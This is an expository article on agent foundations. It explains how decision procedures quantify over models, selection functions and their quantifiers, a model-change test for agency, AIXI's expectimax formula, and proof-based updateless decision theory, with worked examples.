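# Quantifying over models in an agent's decision procedure

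## Agents, models and quantifiers

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. To choose well, it needs some account of where each action would lead, usually called a model. Some agents keep their model as a separate part. A route planner, for example, has a map, and the same program can give directions for another city if someone swaps in that city's map. A printed list of turns contains no map, but it leads to the same destination provided that someone worked it out correctly beforehand.

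Designers of decision-making programs have the same choice. They can write a procedure that takes a model as an input (an explicit-model strategy) or one that has no such input but acts as if it used a model (an implicit realisation). When there is more than one model to consider, a procedure may have to work whatever model it receives, weigh many models against one another and choose one action, or act only on claims that are true in every model of some set of axioms. These are different ways of quantifying over models, that is, of using "every" or "some" about them, and they are easy to confuse.

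The question comes up in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is and how it can reason reliably. The field borrows from decision theory and mathematical logic, but "model" means something different in each.

### What a procedure outputs and how it gets there

An action is one thing an agent can do when it makes a choice, and an outcome is what results. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the type of a policy as O → A, a function from observations to actions, and warn that the space of policies is much larger to search than the space of actions. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

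A decision procedure is the rule or program an agent uses to choose its action or policy. Different procedures can produce the same outputs, so the outputs alone do not identify the procedure. For example, an XOR gate is a small circuit that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and a neural network can give the same answers with a completely different internal structure. A reader gave this example in the comments under *Embedded World-Models*, an online post about agents that are smaller than the world they have to represent.

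The dispute there was over ideal theories of rationality. Another reader had complained that such theories describe a rule of the form "search all the strategies an agent could run and follow the best", which is not itself a strategy anyone can run. A strong chess player who has consulted nobody may still move much as if they had consulted all possible chess players and weighted their advice by their record. A third reader answered with minimax, the exhaustive search of a game's possible continuations. No one can run it in full for chess, but searching a few moves ahead and roughly evaluating the resulting positions makes a decent chess program. This is a fair defence of ideals as a starting point for engineers, but it does not justify inferring from a player's good moves that the player is running a search.

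### Two meanings of "model"

In decision theory the model is a world model, a description of how actions lead to outcomes, with or without probabilities. Suppose a traveller can drive over a bridge or take a ferry, and does not know whether the bridge is open. There are two world models, one in which the bridge is open and one in which it is closed, and the outcomes are hours of travel.

| Action | Model 1: bridge open | Model 2: bridge closed |
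|---|---|---|
| Drive to the bridge | 1 | 5 |
| Take the ferry | 2 | 2 |

Logic starts with sentences whose words do not yet have a fixed meaning. An interpretation specifies a collection of things to talk about (the domain) and which of them each name and predicate picks out. An interpretation that makes all the sentences true is a model of them. Logicians call the set of sentences a theory and its members axioms.

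A theory can have several models, some of them very different from what its author had in mind. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, gives a theory about sprinters with three names, b, g and p, and one predicate, J. Its three sentences state that J is true of b, false of g and true of p. The intended domain consists of runners. Now let the domain be the numbers 3, 4 and 5, let b, g and p name them in that order, and read J as "is an odd number". Since 3 and 5 are odd and 4 is not, the numbers are also a model of the theory, and its three sentences do not distinguish them from the runners.

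A scientist's model describes something in the world, whereas a logician's model is the thing that a theory describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* includes an awkward case between the two. When a scientist captures a phenomenon in a differential equation, it is unclear whether the model is the equation or the functions that solve it.

The same ambiguity arises for agents. A world model written as a table, like the traveller's, specifies every travel time. One written as a list of sentences ("the ferry takes two hours", "the bridge route takes one hour or five") is a theory in the logician's sense. Both columns of the table fit that theory, so an agent that holds a single description may have several logical models without having listed any of them.

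### Quantifiers

The two basic quantifiers are "for all" and "there is". Each needs a domain, since "all of them arrive on time" is neither true nor false until someone has fixed who "them" refers to. Given a domain, a quantifier works like a function that takes a table assigning true or false to each thing in the domain and returns a single true or false.

In this example, the domain is the traveller's two actions and the property is "arrives within three hours". In model 1 both actions have this property, so "for all" returns true. In model 2 only the ferry has it, so "for all" returns false but "there is" returns true.

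The same pattern works for values other than truth values. In each model, the minimum takes the table of travel times and returns one time: 1 hour in model 1 and 2 hours in model 2. If A is the set of actions and B the set of values, "for all", "there is", the minimum and the maximum all have the type (A → B) → B, meaning that they take a map from actions to values and return one value. An operation that returns the chosen action instead of its value has the type (A → B) → A and is called a selection function. The best-known example is arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Demski and Garrabrant treat it as the simplest model of optimisation.

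### Three ways to quantify over models

A procedure can be defined for every model. The traveller's rule might be "given a table of travel times, take the fastest route". It returns the bridge for model 1 and the ferry for model 2, and it would return a route for any other table of the same shape. The word "every" is part of the description of the rule. The rule itself uses only one model each time it is applied.

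A procedure can also use a class of models together to make one choice. The traveller who has both tables and must leave now could average the travel times. At even odds the bridge takes 3 hours on average and the ferry takes 2, so the ferry is faster. If the chance that the bridge is open is above three in four, the bridge is faster on average. A cautious traveller could compare worst cases instead and would take the ferry whatever the odds. Both methods include the models in the computation, and the choice can depend on how they are combined.

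The standard large-scale example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, AIXI weighs all computable environments at once. A program q that would produce the agent's observations and rewards gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward under this weighted mixture of environments.

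A procedure can also require a claim to hold in every model of a theory. Suppose the theory consists of the two sentences about the ferry and the bridge. "The ferry takes less than three hours" is true in both columns, but "The bridge is faster than the ferry" is true in only one. A traveller who acts only on claims true in both columns takes the ferry, without using odds or averages.

This requirement is stricter than it looks, because the axioms, rather than the designer, determine the class of models. Every interpretation that makes the axioms true counts, including unintended ones, such as the one in which numbers stood in for sprinters. The travel theory therefore also needs the axiom that two is less than three. Without it, the theory has a model in which "less than" means something else and the claim about the ferry is false.

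### Proof, arithmetic and self-reference

A theory usually has infinitely many models, many of them infinite, so nobody can inspect them all one at a time. By the completeness theorem, a sentence of first-order logic is provable from a theory's axioms exactly when it is true in every model of the theory. (In first-order logic, "for all" and "there is" range over individual things, not over collections of them.) A proof is a finite string that a machine can check, so it can establish that a sentence is true in every model without anyone inspecting the models.

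An example from algebra illustrates both halves of the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four axioms for structures called abelian groups: x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z; x + 0 = x; x + (−x) = 0; and x + y = y + x. The sentence "0 + x = x for every x" has a two-step proof, since 0 + x equals x + 0 by the last axiom and x + 0 equals x by the second. So it holds in every abelian group, including ones nobody has thought of. The sentence "some number other than 0 gives 0 when added to itself" is true on a clock face, where twelve o'clock is zero and six plus six is therefore zero, but false among the integers. So the axioms neither prove nor refute it, and one can know this without searching for a proof.

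Peano arithmetic is the theory that matters most in agent foundations. The logic textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes it as the standard axiomatization of arithmetic. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, by which a property that the language can express holds of every number if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. Sentences of arithmetic can encode many claims about other subjects, including what a computer program will output. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Given the machine's design, one can write a sentence of Peano arithmetic that is true if and only if the ball lands in the top chute.

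The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which form its standard model, but they also have other models. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, a dialogue on the subject, gives a simple example in which a set of number axioms allows three extra objects, A, B and C, in a loop, each the successor of the one before. Adding an axiom that no number equals itself plus three rules out the loop. In Peano arithmetic, induction rules out loops of every length. But neither induction nor any further first-order axioms true of the ordinary numbers can rule out extra objects that come after all the ordinary numbers and form chains without beginning or end. Models with such extra objects are called nonstandard.

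The extra elements of a nonstandard model matter when arithmetic is used to reason about proofs. A logician can give every formula and every proof a code number, so that "n is the code of a proof of P" becomes a statement about the arithmetic of n, and "P is provable" becomes "there is a number that codes a proof of P". But "there is" ranges over the whole domain, which in a nonstandard model includes the extra elements. One of these may pass the arithmetical test for coding a proof of P although no one could ever write that proof down. *Löb, Gödel and vice versa* calls such objects "spurious" proofs, and the axioms cannot exclude them.

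The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) states Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems for any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic: some sentences of the system's language can be neither proved nor disproved in it, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. This is compatible with the completeness theorem, because a sentence that the axioms leave undecided is true in some models and false in others. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has a model in which the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is false, because a nonstandard element of that model satisfies the formula for "x encodes a proof that 0 = 1".

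Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself, though one might expect it to prove this for every sentence P. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem reads □(□P → P) → □P. Gödel's result about consistency follows when P is "0 = 1". In that case, "if P is provable, then P is true" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", so if Peano arithmetic proved that 0 = 1 is not provable, it would also prove 0 = 1. The theorem also justifies a proof method that looks circular. *Löb's theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, points out that anyone who wants to prove P may assume that P is provable and try to derive P from that.

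The last ingredient is a program that refers to its own source code, which it can do through a technique called quining. The program has two parts, some instructions and a text that is a copy of those instructions. When the program runs, it writes the text out twice, once in quotation marks as data and once without them as code, and the result is its own complete source. The program can then use that source in other computations. A proof-based agent, for instance, uses it to search for proofs about what the agent itself will output.

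### Why an agent cannot take the model for granted

Demski and Garrabrant explain the embedded-agent problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from his button presses to pictures on a screen. He can keep in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and which action she takes is one more fact about it. Alexei can apply arg max to his function, but Emmy has no such function, only an environment that contains her.

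Soares and Fallenstein argue that telling Emmy to go through her available actions, work out what would happen under each, and take the best is not yet a full specification. If the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, it will take exactly one action, and someone still has to define what "would happen" if it took a different one.

The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain not to take the action, this is 0/0, so probability theory does not define it.

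A popular fix is to say that no real agent is completely certain, since its hardware might fail. This makes the division possible, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that the resulting numbers are any good. Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent concludes that going right would mean it was insane, with all the bad consequences of insanity, so it keeps going left without learning where the right path goes.

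Copies of the agent make the problem harder. Soares and Fallenstein put a deterministic agent in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do) against an exact copy of itself. The two players can't physically influence each other, but they are bound to act alike. An analysis that varies one player's move while holding the other's fixed wrongly recommends betrayal. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, there was no accepted answer for cases where the copy runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or agrees with the agent only 98% of the time.

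A designer outside the problem can plug in one program after another and see which does best, so the designer has a function from programs to outcomes. This makes the problem look easy, but Demski and Garrabrant observe that the designer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. An agent inside the world has to make the division itself.

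It is also why so much of the field's literature rests on logic. Demski, Garrabrant, Soares and Fallenstein all wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced an introduction to Löb's theorem, in which Patrick LaVictoire explained that the institute's papers kept citing the 1955 theorem because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

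Emmy has a further problem, which the box with the ball and the two chutes illustrates. An agent may be unsure where the ball will come out because it does not know which machine is inside. This is empirical uncertainty, and looking inside the box removes it. But an agent that knows the exact design can still be unsure, because the machine is too complicated to follow through. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty and consider it unavoidable for an agent reasoning about the world it is part of. Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner who knows the design also knows everything that follows from it.

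The agent also cannot adopt probabilities that respect all the logical consequences, because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. Starting from an inconsistent assignment and updating on each new theorem also fails, because the beliefs swing wildly and never settle on reasonable estimates. Logical inductors are an attempt to do better with a weaker standard, which is that no efficient trader can exploit the probabilities they assign to logical sentences without limit.

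## Strategies that take a model as an argument

Alexei, the video-game player, has a function from his actions to their results, which Emmy lacks. A selection function can take that function and return his next button press. Scott Garrabrant calls the type of selection functions "the type of agency" in *(A → B) → A*, a short post that he introduces as a rant and expects to contain type errors. A stands for the actions and B for their results. Garrabrant interprets the type as representing doing things on purpose, since the action happens because of what it leads to.

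This type is a very loose definition of agency. It includes procedures that return the worst action in every model, and procedures that ignore the model and always return the same action. The interesting cases are those in which the action depends systematically on the model.

### Selection functions and quantifiers

The computer scientists Escardó and Oliva had studied functions of this type years earlier, because they turn up in the analysis of mathematical proofs. *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies* explains them with the example of a driver choosing a petrol station. A function p gives the price at each station, and the driver's selection function takes p and returns a station with the lowest price. If prices change, p changes and the driver may go to a different station, but the selection function stays the same. The same function will also find the cheapest hotel or pair of trousers.

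The matching quantifier is the minimum, which returns the lowest price itself. A selection function e attains a quantifier q when

q(p) = p(e(p)) for every p.

On the right-hand side, e takes the model p and returns an action, and p then gives the value of that action. On the left, q gives a value directly. The two values must always be equal, so e always returns an action with the value that q gives.

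Arg max attains the maximum of any finite table p that assigns values to actions, because the maximum is always one of the entries and arg max returns an action that has it. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and p assigns 5 to left and 10 to right. The maximum of p is 10, arg max returns right, and p(right) is 10. If several actions tie, arg max needs some rule for picking one.

The mean fails the condition if the only actions are left, with a payoff of 5, and right, with a payoff of 10, because neither action has the mean payoff of 7.5. No selection function can satisfy the equation for this p, and the equation has to hold for every p. The failure depends on the set of actions, however. *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction* (Escardó and Oliva, 2009) cites the mean value theorem, by which a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 takes its average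 value somewhere. If the action is the setting of a dial and the payoff rises steadily from 5 to 10 as the dial turns, the halfway setting has a payoff of exactly 7.5.

The logical quantifiers have selection functions, at least over a non-empty set. For example, in any non-empty pub there is a customer such that everybody drinks exactly when that customer drinks. A selection function can find one by returning a non-drinker if there is one, and any customer otherwise. This result is known as the drinker paradox, although it is not a contradiction.

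Attainment matters when a goal is specified by outcome rather than by action. An agent may regard receiving a million dollars as a good outcome even though none of its available moves leads to it. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) calls the quantifier for such a goal unrealistic. Conversely, any selection function e attains, by definition, the quantifier that maps each p to p(e(p)).

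The agent need not maximise. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) uses the same definitions for people who choose the second-best option, and for goals that concern how an outcome comes about. In one example, a judge in a beauty contest only wants to have voted for the winner. The judge's model p takes the judge's own vote x and returns the contestant who then wins, so a good vote is one for which p(x) = x. Only one vote is good if the other judges have already settled the result, but every vote is good if this judge has the casting vote. The judge's goal depends on which vote leads to which winner, while the maximum depends only on which outcomes the agent can bring about.

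### The model-change test

With the earlier payoffs of 5 for left and 10 for right, arg max returns right, and so does a one-line program that contains no table and always returns right. Observing their choices on these payoffs can't distinguish them. If the payoff for right drops to 0, arg max returns left and gets 5, while the one-line program still returns right and gets nothing.

The model-change test, as it may be called, is to change the model and see whether the action changes accordingly. Researchers who took up Garrabrant's type proposed this as the practical difference between a system that reads a model and one whose output merely happens to be optimal. Psychologists use a similar manipulation, called revaluation, on animals.

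*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal definition of agency on the same idea. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it does not count as an agent.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.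 If the experimenter also makes the ice so slippery that the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability only 0.25, the two changes cancel out, and going right again gets the cheese with probability 0.7.

The test is complicated by the fact that the mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the agent settles on a policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which it cannot. If a mouse runs the same course many times and the experimenter moves the cheese permanently, the mouse will learn the new location, but if the cheese is moved for only one run, the mouse will go to the wrong side. So a system can fail the test because it has no model or because its model is out of date.

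The result also depends on what one counts as the system. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who had known about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. Most trained policies are frozen and would not adapt to a changed environment, but the training process would have produced a different policy there. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. However, passing the test does not show that the model is inside the finished program.

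Adaptation also comes in degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes measuring how quickly a system responds to a change and how well it then performs, compared with its performance without the change. By this measure, the thermostat and its designers adapt, but slowly.

### Belief or causal structure

The mouse that doesn't know about the cheese raises the question of what the argument of an (A → B) → A function is. It could be the agent's belief about where its actions lead, or the real causal structure that turns actions into results. Garrabrant's post starts from the causal reading, asking the reader to treat the arrows first as causal arrows and only secondarily as functions. The type then describes a situation in which the causal relationship from A to B causes A to happen.

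The choice of reading makes no difference as long as the agent's beliefs are accurate. When they are not, the outcome the agent aims at can differ from the one it gets, as a comment under *(A → B) → A* points out. If f is the agent's prediction, t the truth and k its way of choosing, the agent aims at f(k(f)) and gets t(k(f)). For example, an agent that still believes the payoffs are 5 and 10 after the 10 has been cut to 0 goes right, aims at 10 and gets 0. It attains the maximum in its model, which is all that the equation q(p) = p(e(p)) guarantees.

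The causal reading is hard to turn into a program. One attempt to write out such an agent got stuck at the step where the agent takes in the actual causal structure. A program can compute a forecast from data, such as "on the evidence so far, right pays 10", but it cannot compute the fact itself. A component that returned the fact would have to be a black box whose code nobody could write. The attempt ended by going back to beliefs and splitting the agent into two selection functions. One picks a forecast, given a score for how well each possible forecast fits the observations, and the other picks an action, given the forecast.

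This objection is serious if the causal reading is meant as a design, but less so if it is meant as a description. If an agent learns from observation, the real structure affects its evidence, which affects its forecast, which in turn affects its action. An outside observer can then truthfully report that the agent went right because going right had the higher payoff. Only the belief reading gives a designer something to build, and the designer must also keep the belief accurate.

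### Why different models must lead to the same action

Garrabrant also argues that any function of this type must be lossy, meaning it returns the same action for some different models. Counting is enough to show this for small sets. If there are two actions and each can yield 0, 5 or 10, there are 3² = 9 models but only two actions to return.

Counting is not enough when the sets are infinite, so Garrabrant uses a fixed-point theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere. For ordinary sets, suppose a strategy never returned the same action for two different models. It would then return each action for at most one model, and we could build a new model that differs from all the models for which it returns an action. If the strategy returns action a for a model m, the new model gives a any value other than the one m gives it, which is possible as long as B has at least two elements. If the strategy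 returns a for no model, any value will do. The strategy then has no action left for the new model, so it must return the same action for some different models.

Garrabrant wants this result because of games. In a game between two agents, each agent's action determines how the other's actions lead to payoffs, and so fixes the other's model. The models in turn fix the actions, which makes a loop. Garrabrant suggests that the loop makes sense only if the functions lose information, since otherwise they could produce a contradiction.

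However, losing information does not guarantee consistency. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Both can use arg max, which loses as much information as the theorem requires. But the first player does best by matching the second, and the second does best by differing from the first, so no pair of actions is stable. A commenter on the post also objected that the theorem is too weak to be useful, because everyone already knew that two functions can have the same arg max.

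Suppose the model-change test cuts the payoff for going right from 10 to 6. Arg max still goes right, as does the one-line program. For every strategy that reads its model, some changes to the model leave the action the same. A changed action is therefore evidence that the system uses the model, but an unchanged action shows very little unless the tester knows that the change should have changed the action.

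### Averaging, worst cases and sampling

So far the strategy has received one model at a time. In the following table, an agent has to choose between two actions without knowing which of three models is right. The models have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Action | Model 1 (0.5) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.2) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | −20 | 4 | −20 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

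The traveller's two methods, averaging and comparing worst cases, give different results here. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 for X and 3 for Y, so the averaging rule selects X. The worst case is −20 for X and 3 for Y, so the worst-case rule selects Y. A third method, the sampling rule, which statisticians call Thompson sampling, draws one model at random according to the probabilities and selects the best option in that model. X is best in models 1 and 2 and Y is best in model 3, so the rule selects X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2.

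The rules respond to different features of the table. Suppose X loses 2,000 in model 3 instead of 20. Its average falls to −392, so the averaging rule switches to Y, as it would for any loss above 25. The sampling rule still picks X four times in five, because it uses only the ranking of the actions within each model, not the size of the differences. The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities, so it would pick Y even if model 3 had a one-in-a-million chance. This makes it attractive for an agent that has no trustworthy probabilities, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of such agents, builds on it. But the result then depends heavily on which models are admitted, since a single far-fetched one can determine the action.

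In this one-off choice, sampling is slightly worse than averaging: it earns 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 on average, while averaging earns 4. But sampling requires solving only one model at a time, and an agent that samples repeatedly will sometimes act on a less likely model and may learn from the result.

### The order of the operators

Averaging and the worst case both use arg max as the operator over actions. As the operator over models, averaging uses the mean and the worst case uses the minimum. The mean and the minimum each take a map from models to payoffs and return one payoff, so they are quantifiers in Escardó and Oliva's sense, with models as their domain. Escardó and Oliva define a product of two quantifiers, which applies the inner one to each row of a table and the outer one to the resulting column of values. One of their examples is the largest value, over x, of an integral over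 y. If x is the action and y the model, this is the averaging rule for infinitely many models.

The value that a quantifier over models assigns to an action does not have to equal the action's payoff in any model. For example, action X averages 4, although it yields either 10 or −20. This does no harm, because the agent chooses the action, not the model.

The value of the table is 4 with the maximum outside and the mean inside, but 8.6 if the operators are swapped. The swapped version first finds the best payoff in each model, which gives 10, 10 and 3, and then averages them, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. An agent could expect this payoff if someone told it the true model before it acted. The difference of 4.6 is the value of that information, and an agent that computes 8.6 without having it overestimates the payoff it can expect.

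With the minimum, the swap does in general change the result, but not in this table, because Y's payoff is 3 everywhere. Escardó and Oliva imagine that the driver chooses the station and its owner then chooses the most expensive fuel. Say that station P sells two fuels at 4 and 9, and station Q sells them at 8 and 5. The driver would pay 9 at P and 8 at Q, so the driver goes to Q. If the owner had to announce the fuel first, the driver would go to P for the first fuel and pay 4, or to Q for the second and pay 5, so the owner would announce the second. An agent that uses the worst-case rule is in the position of the driver who moves first, with the world in place of the owner.

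### AIXI

AIXI applies the averaging rule to a whole lifetime of actions. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains how it combines older ideas. If an agent knew the true probabilities of its environment, sequential decision theory would give it the best policy. Since it does not know them, it uses a weighted mixture of possible environments, as Bayesians do. Hutter includes every computable environment, following Epicurus, who taught that we should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and gives simpler environments more weight, following Ockham.

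Hutter fits the result on one line, though he warns that nobody should expect to grasp its full meaning from there. In the version below, braces show what each operator ranges over:

aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | the current step and the last step of the agent's life |
| aₖ | the action at step k |
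| oₖ, rₖ | the observation and the reward that follow it |
| q | a program that stands for one possible environment (no longer a quantifier) |
| U | a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | the length of q in bits |
| Σ | a sum over whatever the braces contain |

The rightmost sum in the formula adds the weights, 2^(−ℓ(q)), of all programs q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. AIXI learns by excluding programs whose output would have differed from what it observed up to step k − 1. It never needs to revise the weights of the remaining programs, because dividing them all by the same total would not change which action is best.

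The bracket in the middle is the total reward from now to the end. Multiplying it by the weight of the programs that lead there and summing over everything the agent might see gives an average, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains. The maxima come between the sums because the agent will choose again at every step, taking the best action available at the time.

The position of each maximum depends on what the agent will know when it chooses that action. The maximum over aₖ₊₁ is inside the sum over oₖrₖ because the agent will have seen oₖ and rₖ by then and can respond to them. It is outside the sum over programs because the agent still won't know which program is the true one.

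Suppose a prize of 10 is behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in the other, and the two environments have equal weight. The agent can take a sure 6 now, or wait and then open one door. It learns nothing by waiting, so either door gives 5 on average, and it should take the 6. If the sum over environments is wrongly placed outside the later maximum, the calculated value of waiting is 10, because the best door in each environment gives 10. The agent then waits, even though it will have to choose a door without knowing which environment it is in. The formula printed in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) has the sum in this outer position, so taken literally, it describes an agent that assumes it will know its environment from the second step onwards.

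If the agent can also pay 1 to look behind the doors, looking has a value of 10 − 1 = 9 under the correct formula, so the agent looks. The maximum over doors is now taken inside a sum over observations that reveal where the prize is. AIXI therefore has no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI settles the trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicitly, by valuing information exactly as much as it is worth to later choices.

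*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a tidier definition of AIXI in two steps. It first merges the whole class of environments into a single mixture environment ξ. For any sequence of actions, the probability that ξ assigns to a sequence of observations and rewards is the weighted average of the probabilities that the separate environments assign to it. The paper then defines AIXI as the policy that is optimal in ξ. Under this definition, AIXI is an ordinary explicit-model strategy with ξ as its one argument, and all the quantifying over models happens in the construction of ξ.

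ξ is not an entirely ordinary model, though. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) warns that AIXI is not simply the agent that knows its environment with ξ put in the environment's place, because ξ is not a true probability measure. Some programs stop producing output at some point, and the probabilities of what comes next can then add up to less than one.

*From AGI to ASI* repeats the standard result that AIXI maximises reward averaged over all computable environments under these length-based weights, known as the universal prior. It also says that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence by averaging an agent's performance over the same environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Because the score uses the same kind of average as AIXI, AIXI's top score cannot show that the weights are right. The weights also depend on the choice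 of U, since a program that is short for one machine may be longer for another. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this dependence slight.

No program can compute AIXI, so it is a theoretical standard rather than a design. Kim and Lee, who propose the model-free agent AIQI, report a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that shows a weakness of deterministic policies, including AIXI. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then for any such policy and any margin below a quarter, there is some environment in which the policy keeps falling short of the best achievable value by more than that margin. An agent that maximises average reward across its models can stop testing a model, even the true one, once the test seems likely to lose too much reward. The sampling rule still acts on such a model occasionally, as long as the model has any weight left.

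## Proof search as a test of every model of a theory

AIXI chooses actions using a mixture of environments given in its definition, and it is not part of any of them. A proof-based agent takes no model as input. It is part of the world it reasons about, and it contains that world's source code, its own source code, and a theory such as Peano arithmetic for reasoning about both. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if my program returns a, the outcome is o" and takes the action with the best proved outcome.

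### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Vladimir Nesov's post *Controlling Constant Programs* explains the idea with Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone or both boxes. Nesov writes the situation as a program, world(), which calls agent() once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. The program has no inputs, so its code determines its output, and it has no variable that anyone could set to "take one box".

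Substituting different actions for the calls to agent() in world() is not a reliable way to compare them, because the outcome can depend on the agent's decision in other ways. To show this, Nesov changes the program so that the prediction comes from agent2(), which has quite different code but always returns the same answer as agent(). Replacing only the call to agent() then holds the prediction fixed, which makes taking both boxes look $1,000 better. In another version, the world program takes the agent's action as an explicit argument. Nesov thinks this tempts people to make the same mistake, because the argument covers one way in which the outcome depends on the decision and leaves out the prediction.

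He concludes that a problem statement should not specify how the outcome depends on the agent. The agent should work this out by proving from the code that it gets $1,000,000 if agent() returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both". The agent does not know the output of world() in advance. Its decision makes one of the two if-clauses true, and the outcome follows.

### The algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call their version of this agent proof-based updateless decision theory, or proof-based UDT. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, on which it builds, evaluates a choice as the output of an algorithm, wherever in the world that algorithm happens to run. The procedure receives a description of the environment E(), a description of the agent A(), a finite set of actions, and a finite list of outcomes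 sorted from best to worst. It then runs as follows:

1. Go through the outcomes in order, starting with the best.
2. For each outcome o, go through the actions one at a time.
3. If Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then E() = o", return a and stop.
4. If no pair of outcome and action passes this test, return the first action in the set.

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent's possible outcomes are 3 (it betrays a cooperating opponent), 2 (both cooperate), 1 (both betray) and 0 (it cooperates and is betrayed). The procedure first looks for a proof that some action yields 3. The copy does whatever the agent does, so cooperating yields 2 and betraying yields 1. The procedure therefore finds no proof for 3, moves on to 2, finds a proof for cooperating, and returns that action. It doesn't need the copy's location in the environment as an input, because a proof about E()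 has to account for every part of E() that affects the result.

To make the agent use this procedure on itself, the designer sets A() equal to the procedure applied to E() and A(). Quining makes this possible, and the finished agent has no inputs.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) run the same search over policies in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In their example, a blackmailer who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome is to lose nothing, and there is a proof that the agent loses nothing if its policy is to refuse, since the blackmailer will read the code, foresee the refusal and not release the virus, so the procedure returns "refuse".

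An unsuccessful search through infinitely many proofs never ends, so the procedure needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any program will eventually stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to write a practical program. They worry more about environments that involve chance, where no action provably leads to one particular outcome, and environments containing other agents that are searching for proofs about this agent.

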